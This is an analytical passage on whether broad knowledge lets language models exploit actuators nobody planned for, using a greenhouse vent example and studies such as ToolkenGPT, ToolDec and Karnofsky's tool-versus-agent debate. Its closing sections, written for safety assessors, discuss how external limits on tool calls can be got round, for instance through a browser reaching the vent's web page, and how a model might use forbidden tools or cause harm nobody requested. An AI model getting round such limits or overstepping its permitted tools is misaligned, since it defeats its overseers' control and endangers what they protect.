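No manual can contain facts about the present state of the world, such as the ripples. A description of `set_vent` can include the maximum opening and the wind limit, but not the fact that somebody left a ladder against the greenhouse vent this morning. The model needs a camera, a sensor or a person to find that out.

Other facts concern how materials behave. The cheapest recipe in the protein experiments produced 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in a 384-well plate, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. Ginkgo's staff also had to find out which solutions formed solids and how to dispense thick liquids accurately. Somebody could add these facts to a description only after discovering them.

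Routine steps, such as stirring a mixture or letting it cool, are easier to add. People leave them out because they seem obvious, and the AutoLabs results suggest that mentioning them solves much of the problem.

Giving a model a picture helps only if it can recognise what matters in it. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond APIs* with PhysTool-Bench, a set of 2,510 pictures of places such as workshops and kitchens, each with a task. The tools are ordinary objects such as saws and vacuum cleaners. The model has to pick the ones the task needs and put them in order, but it doesn't move anything or receive a description of any tool. On average, a picture contains 8.6 tools and the task needs 3.1 of them.

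The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave exactly the right list in the right order 21.0% of the time, or 32.1% when extra tools weren't penalised. Models struggled even to name everything in the picture. The best at this, Qwen3-VL-Plus, scored 62.4% on a measure that penalises both missed and invented objects.

Ma and colleagues examined 100 of Gemini's failures. Of the needed tools it left out, 41% were ones it had named when listing the picture's contents but hadn't chosen for the task, 37% were clearly visible but not recognised, and 22% were hidden or too small to recognise. The researchers conclude that the main problem is a lack of practical knowledge of what tools are for, rather than poor visual recognition. Both seem to matter, given how many clearly visible tools the model failed to recognise.

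The low scores are partly due to the test itself. One member of the research team tried 100 of the tasks and matched the answer key only 38% of the time, though 75% on subjects they knew well. Many tasks may therefore have more than one reasonable answer. Gemini also helped write the tasks and check the answers, which could have given it an advantage over the other models. Image-generation software made most of the pictures, but Gemini did about equally well on a smaller set of real photographs. The results don't include the strongest models of late 2026.

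*Embodied First Exam* (2026) presents a more direct test, in which general-purpose coding agents have to read the interfaces of 47 robots of nine types and work out how to control them. It measures performance separately for agents with complete simulator data about the robot's surroundings and for agents limited to the robot's own sensors.

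## Judging whether broad knowledge sets these models apart from narrow systems

The safety claim about new actuators depends on an argument with four steps:

1. A language model can send a request to any actuator that accepts text.
2. Its general knowledge covers what the actuator does and what it is good for.
3. The model can therefore exploit actuators that its developers never considered.
4. A narrow system can't, because it lacks both the channel and the knowledge.

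The channel carries a description to the system and the system's requests to the actuator. "Exploit" is vaguer, since it could mean using an actuator for its stated purpose, such as opening a vent to cool the tomatoes, or finding a use that the description doesn't mention. Nearly all the experiments in the earlier sections measured use for stated purposes. Unmentioned uses are the greater safety concern because a developer or a tool's maker is less likely to have planned for them.

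### Older arguments about knowledge and action

People were arguing about parts of this long before language models could call tools. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised a charity, now called MIRI, that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute had neglected the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. He used "tool" in a special sense, to mean an AI that only gives people information, such as Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to accept or ignore.

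In Karnofsky's account, a tool AI and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool AI then displays the result, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. Karnofsky believed that even an AI far more capable than people could work this way, and that people should assume by default that it will. On this view, even very broad knowledge doesn't by itself let a system exploit anything.

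*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* summarises two replies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that such a system would not be trivial to build, and that it was not obvious developers should or would build advanced AI that way. The writer Gwern argued that AIs limited to computation would be less intelligent and less efficient, which gives developers a reason to let them act. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern adds that even a safe system that only answers questions can be misused.

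Karnofsky was right that the two steps can be separated. A cautious grower could set the harness to only display the model's call to `set_vent`, then adjust the vent by hand. But this has not become the default, since many popular products run the calls automatically.

Karnofsky wrote about programmers who leave the execution step out of their own AI. But with today's models, a customer often adds that step by connecting a server, and the model's developer may never learn what the model is connected to. So the same weights can be a tool AI in one product and an agent in another.

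Karnofsky allowed that a tool AI might have a fixed set of safe actions for collecting data, such as queries to Google's API, and that people could drop steps of human review one domain at a time as experience showed they weren't needed. But an MCP server can add a tool that takes actions to its list during a session, and nobody reviews the new domain unless the harness is set up to request approval first.

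*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes a different case against the argument. It expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, and argues that a bounded task doesn't require bounded knowledge. Its main example is machine translation. A good translator needs to know about sport, chemistry, human motives and much else, so developers train translation systems on general text. Although one Google system with 278 million weights did nothing but translate, across 12 language pairs, its internal representations of sentences clustered by meaning, largely independent of language.

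If the grower gave such a system the description of `set_vent` and a request to cool the tomatoes, it would translate both into French. It can read the description and write text that a harness could run, and it may well represent the fact that vents let out heat. But it wouldn't open the vent, because its training rewarded only translation. So a channel and broad knowledge aren't enough for exploitation. A model also needs training to apply its knowledge to whatever the user asks for, which the developers of general assistants deliberately provide.

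Drexler describes a translation system as a function from text to text, but this description alone doesn't make a system narrow, since it also fits a language model that calls tools. The translator is limited by its training and by people only reading its output. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are bounded as naturally as translation, and warns that similar knowledge applied to unconstrained profit-seeking by autonomous companies could create enormous risks. An assistant that accepts any request and any tool is closer to that unconstrained case than to translation.

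### The chess network

The claim that narrow systems lack both the channel and the knowledge is easiest to test on AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes its outputs. The chess network gives a probability to each of 4,672 possible moves. That number comes from the 64 squares a piece could start from, times 73 kinds of move:

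- 56 moves in the directions a queen can go
- 8 knight moves
- 9 ways to promote a pawn to a knight, bishop or rook

None of these outputs opens a vent. The inputs are equally specific. They encode the position of the pieces and a few facts such as whether castling is still legal, so the grower cannot enter a description.

AlphaZero's learning method is much more general than its network. AlphaZero also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the input and output layers are different for each game. The shogi network has 11,259 possible moves, while a move in Go is a point on the board. Developers could build a version for greenhouses in the same way, with outputs for the vents and a simulator to practise in. But they would have considered the vents in advance, so the system wouldn't be exploiting something its developers never thought of.

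The missing channel is easy to add, however, as it is for almost any program, but a channel is useless to a system that has no information about what it controls. A programmer could write a harness that treats each chess move as a vent setting, so that moving the king's pawn two squares opens the east vents halfway. The network could then move the vents, but it would choose settings that correspond to winning chess moves, and the tomatoes would do no better than if the vents were set at random.

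### The classical planner

A classical planner is a better challenge to the argument, because it can use an actuator it has never met and it has no general knowledge at all. Planners of this kind date back to the early decades of AI research. The program gets a list of facts about the present, a goal, and a formal description of each action: what has to be true before the action, and which facts it adds and removes. Here are two actions for the greenhouse, with a lock on the vents to make the problem slightly harder:

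```text
unlock_vent(zone)
  needs:   shut(zone)
  adds:    unlocked(zone)

open_vent(zone)
  needs:   shut(zone), unlocked(zone), calm
  adds:    open(zone), cool(zone)
  removes: shut(zone), hot(zone)
```

Let s be the set of facts that are true now. An action a can run if everything it needs is in s, and the new set of facts is

s′ = (s − removes(a)) ∪ adds(a)

Suppose the east zone is hot, its vents are shut and the day is calm. The goal is `cool(east)`. Only `open_vent` adds that fact, but it needs `unlocked(east)`, which isn't true yet. `unlock_vent` adds `unlocked(east)`, and everything it needs is already true. So the planner returns a two-step plan, unlock and then open, which is certain to work if the formal description is right.

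The planner can use vents without having been trained on them, so broad knowledge is not strictly necessary for using a new actuator. A planner also handles renamed tools more reliably than a language model. If the grower renames `open_vent` to `Tool_a2fb`, the planner returns the same plan, whereas the language models that Qi and colleagues tested made far more errors with unfamiliar names.

Whether the planner counts as a narrow system depends partly on the definition. The same program could schedule deliveries or run a lift, so it's general in what it can plan for, but all its knowledge comes from people, such as whoever wrote that an open vent cools a zone. The schema for `set_vent` doesn't include that fact, and the planner can't read the ordinary sentences in which the grower might have mentioned it.

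This also limits the planner to uses that somebody has written down. Suppose a worker has been painting the benches, and the grower wants the fumes out by morning. The formal description covers heat but not air quality, so the planner reports that no plan exists. It can handle fumes only after someone thinks of this use and adds `fumes(zone)` to the facts that `open_vent` removes.

### The language model

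A language model given the same request about fumes, and a description that mentions only temperature, could infer that open vents let the fumes out, because that fact appears many times in its training data. It might also infer that the vents should stay open for a few hours and that the seedlings shouldn't get too cold in the meantime.

In some of the earlier experiments, models filled gaps this way. In the study by Guo and colleagues, the model supplied the Latin title of Newton's *Principia* when a tool required only a full title. Coscientist got one method name from a manual and most of its chemistry from general knowledge. The planner would have needed someone to write out these facts for it.

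The same knowledge also covers harmful uses. A model that knows why seedlings need warmth could work out that opening the nursery vents on a freezing night would kill them, even though the description doesn't mention frost. This is the best reason to treat broad knowledge as a real difference between language models and planners. A planner can find only the uses that follow from the vents' written effects, while the uses a language model can find depend on everything it learned about air, plants, buildings and people, which no developer has listed.

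But general knowledge only gives the model a likely guess about a tool. *ToolkenGPT* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a case from VirtualHome, a simulated household. The instructions for one task mention sitting at a desk, and all the prompted models planned to `SIT` on the `desk`. Their knowledge of English misled them because `SIT` has a narrower meaning in VirtualHome, "sit on", and the simulator doesn't let anyone sit on a desk. The successful plan used the chair.

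A planner with a correct formal description would not have made that mistake. Using an unfamiliar actuator usually involves both facts about the ordinary world, such as how fumes behave, and conventions that the tool's makers invented. General knowledge helps most with the facts and is least reliable on the conventions.

### One learned token for each tool

A chess network and a language model differ in so many ways that comparing them can't separate the effect of the channel from the effect of knowledge. Two studies from 2023 compare language models that have different channels.

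Hao and colleagues gave a language model a separate output for each tool. A model normally scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing a list of numbers for that token, w, with its current hidden state, h. The ToolkenGPT method adds an extra list for each tool, which the researchers call a toolken, and lets the tools compete with ordinary words:

P(token i) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

The sum runs over all the words and all the tools. When the model picks a tool, the harness shows the model a few demonstrations of that tool so that it can fill in the inputs. Training is fast because it adjusts only the new lists of numbers. On one small model, learning the toolkens took two minutes on a single graphics card. A common method of training the model itself took 40 minutes on eight larger cards, though it scored slightly higher.

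The toolkens worked well for tools seen in training. On questions that needed one of 13 arithmetic functions, a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights answered 73% correctly with toolkens and 57% when it had to learn the tools from its input. But each new tool needed its own training examples. In a test with 30 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, accuracy was 56% with ten real examples per relation and 95% with 40. With 40 examples per relation made up by ChatGPT, it was only 52%.

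In *Syntax Error-Free and Generalizable Tool Use for LLMs via Finite-State Decoding*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without those examples. They trained toolkens for 4 of the 13 arithmetic functions and asked questions that needed the other 9. They also trained on 30 database relations and tested with up to 234, up to 204 of them new. ToolkenGPT's accuracy dropped sharply in both tests.

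Their own method, ToolDec, has one marker for starting a call to any tool. After the marker, the model spells out the tool's name in ordinary tokens, and a program blocks any token that couldn't lead to a name on the list. If V is the set of tokens still allowed, each token a in V gets the probability

P′(a) = P(a) / Σ P(b), summed over every b in V

Suppose the list contains `add`, `exp`, `square` and `sqrt`, and the question asks for the area of a square with sides of 5. After the marker, the model can write only "add", "exp" or "sq". It writes "sq", and can then continue only with "uare" or "rt". Choosing between `square` and `sqrt` still takes some knowledge of geometry.

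ToolDec's accuracy stayed about the same when most of the tools were new, and on arithmetic problems with several steps it was eight times ToolkenGPT's. But ToolDec still didn't solve many of these problems, because ToolkenGPT's score was so low. Even with all 13 tools in training, ToolkenGPT had solved only 15% of such problems in Hao and colleagues' tests, and it scored much lower when most of the tools were new. Zhang and colleagues left this experiment out of a later version of their paper.

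ToolDec's input contained only tool names, such as `number_of_children`, without descriptions. The model had seen the words in those names during pretraining, so it could connect them to a question about someone's family. A new toolken is a list of numbers that training has not adjusted, so the model cannot connect it to any topic.

Knowledge may not explain the difference, because the comparison also changed how the model could call a tool. ToolkenGPT had no working output for a new tool, just as the chess network has none for a vent. Spelling out the name gave the model both a way to call the tool and a clue about its purpose. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues would have had to make the model spell out random strings instead of the names. They remark that rewriting abstract names should help a model choose, which suggests that they expected it to do worse without meaningful ones.

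The earlier renaming experiments supply part of the missing comparison because they changed the tools' names but not how the tools were presented to the model. GPT-6.1 Sol still usually chose the right tool under an unfamiliar name, but it had a description, which ToolDec did not. A model can evidently apply its pretrained knowledge to a tool through either the tool's name or its description, and a toolken provides neither.

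### Does the channel do most of the work?

A sceptic could say that the argument overstates the importance of knowledge. Google Maps held detailed road data in 2012 but couldn't drive, because nobody had connected it to a car. Language models contained information about vents for years before anyone let them open one. On this view, the change came from programmers writing harnesses, schemas and servers. The physical examples seem to support this. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the machine protocols that GPT-5's experiments relied on, and each new robot in the HexaShell system needed hundreds of lines of adapter code.

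Zhang and colleagues report some results that support the sceptic. They added ToolDec's blocking to ToolLLaMA, which Qin and colleagues had trained on an online marketplace of tools. This left the model's weights, and therefore its knowledge, unchanged. The table covers two hard groups of requests involving tools absent from ToolLLaMA's training.

| Requests | Version | Made at least one faulty call | Reached an answer |
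|---|---|---|---|
| Several tools from one category | Original | 39% | 32% |
| Several tools from one category | With blocking | 0% | 42% |
| Tools from several categories | Original | 47% | 18% |
| Tools from several categories | With blocking | 0% | 34% |

On the harder group, repairing the channel nearly doubled the share of requests that got an answer. The original scores had understated the model's ability.

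Even with a channel that never failed, the model didn't reach an answer to 58% of one group of questions and 66% of the other. The measure is also generous, since it counts any answer the model reaches within a set number of steps. On arithmetic problems, where the researchers could check the results, blocking removed all of ToolkenGPT's faulty calls and raised its accuracy from 10.3% to 13.2%, a gain of two problems out of 68.

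The VirtualHome experiment makes the reverse comparison, between several methods that had an equally good channel for issuing actions but different information about those actions. All of them used a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights. In the first row, the model's input included a list of actions and three example plans. The next two rows add methods that force every step to use a valid action and object. ToolkenGPT learned an output for each action and object from 247 training tasks.

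| Method | Only valid actions and objects | Plan could run | Reached the right final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74% | 42% | 20% |
| Prompting, with each step changed to the nearest valid one | 100% | 52% | 24% |
| Prompting, with validity enforced during generation | 100% | 66% | 38% |
| ToolkenGPT | 100% | 82% | 68% |

In the last three rows, every plan used only actions and objects that existed, yet success ranged from 24% to 68%. The two best methods differed by 15 of the 50 test tasks, which is unlikely to be chance. Once a system uses only valid actions and objects, its knowledge of those actions makes a large difference.

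This is good evidence that knowledge helps, but rather poor evidence that the knowledge has to be broad. All the methods started from the same pretrained model, so they had the same general knowledge. ToolkenGPT did better because it had learned how this simulator works, including that desks aren't for sitting on. One accurate line in the description of `SIT` might have had the same effect in that case, but Hao and colleagues didn't test this.

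He and colleagues found a similar pattern in a very small Llama model, where training corrected the format of the tool calls but barely improved the choice of tool. Larger models choose tools much better. They know more about the world, but they also follow instructions better and keep track of longer inputs, so comparing models of different sizes can't show which of these matters most.

A clean test of how much broad knowledge helps would compare two models of the same size with the same practice in using tools. The developer would remove everything about plants, weather and buildings from one model's training text, then give both models the same short description of the vents and ask each to clear the paint fumes. If the two did equally well, the sceptic would be largely right. None of the experiments here comes close to this, so although the examples make it hard to doubt that broad knowledge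 helps, how much it helps is uncertain.

A language model's channel is broad partly because its knowledge is broad, so treating the two as separate is also a problem. The model's channel is ordinary text, whereas a planner's is a formal language into which a person translates the world. To use ordinary text, a system has to understand it, and understanding a sentence such as "use it to make the zone less humid" already takes some grasp of humidity. Developers get that understanding by training the model on text about nearly everything.

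The sceptic is right that a model can't control a vent until somebody connects it, and that the quality of the connection can double a score. But a language model takes little effort to connect because it can read. The grower wrote a few lines about `set_vent` and didn't have to explain what vents are for. To connect the planner, the grower had to list every relevant fact, and to connect the chess network usefully, somebody would have had to build and train a new network.

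### Consequences for safety assessments

An assessor can work out everything a planner could do with the greenhouse. If the formal description has ten facts that can each be true or false, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations, and a program can list every one the planner could bring about. Nobody can make such a list for a language model, because it could aim for many effects that it learned about in training and that the description omits, so assessors have to test it instead.

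Tests cover only the tools that the assessor connected. A model that is harmless with a thermometer and a weather forecast may not be harmless once somebody adds the vents. Combinations matter as well, since a tool that reads the customer list and a tool that sends email are each fairly tame until one model has both. With n tools there are

2ⁿ − 1

different sets that a user could connect. For 12 tools that is 4,095 sets, and for 30 it is over a billion. No assessor can test them all, and the tools that users will connect next year may not exist yet.

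A sensible assessment would list the tools the model had and limit its conclusions to them. It could also group tools by what they make possible, such as moving money, sending messages or running code, and require a new test when the model is given a tool from a group it hasn't had before. Including one or two invented tools with short descriptions would give some idea of how well the model copes with a tool nobody planned for.

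Low scores need particularly careful interpretation. A harness that discarded earlier reasoning lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on unfamiliar games, and faulty calls lowered ToolLLaMA's score. The assessor should at least fix any format errors before drawing a conclusion about the model.

Limits enforced outside the model work regardless of how broad its knowledge is. If the control program rejects any command to open the nursery vents beyond 20%, they won't open further, whatever the model writes. This applies Karnofsky's separation of calculation from execution to each tool call. Drexler similarly proposes constraining a system by restricting resources and information at its boundaries. Such limits are useful because nobody has to predict what the model will output.

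Such rules require someone to predict which calls are dangerous. The nursery rule allows an opening of 15% on both a warm day and a freezing night, but on the freezing night that opening would kill the seedlings. The grower could add a temperature rule, but only after thinking of frost. A model with broad knowledge may find a gap that whoever wrote the rules missed. Requiring a person to approve each call helps if that person understands the greenhouse and isn't tired from approving many calls that day.

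A rule also has to cover every route to the actuator. If the vent program has a web page and the model has a browser, blocking `set_vent` accomplishes little. General-purpose tools such as a browser or a command line are the hardest to limit this way, because permission to use one can open routes to many actuators that nobody listed. A model with no tools still has one route, through a person who acts on its advice.

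Finally, the ability to use an actuator is different from a tendency to misuse it. In Drexler's translation example, the system knows about many things it never acts on. Models seldom called forbidden tools in the tests by Kamiński and colleagues, but the requests gave them no reason to. To measure the tendency, an assessor has to give the model such a reason, for example by setting a task that is much easier with the forbidden tool, and then count how often the model uses it.

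The importance of measuring ability and tendency depends on the risk. If a user wants to do harm, ability matters more, because the user supplies the intention and the model only has to comply. If a model might cause harm nobody asked for, ability limits how much harm it can do, and tendency determines how often it does it. A new actuator can change both, because it adds things the model could do and may create a shortcut that no earlier test of the model's behaviour included.
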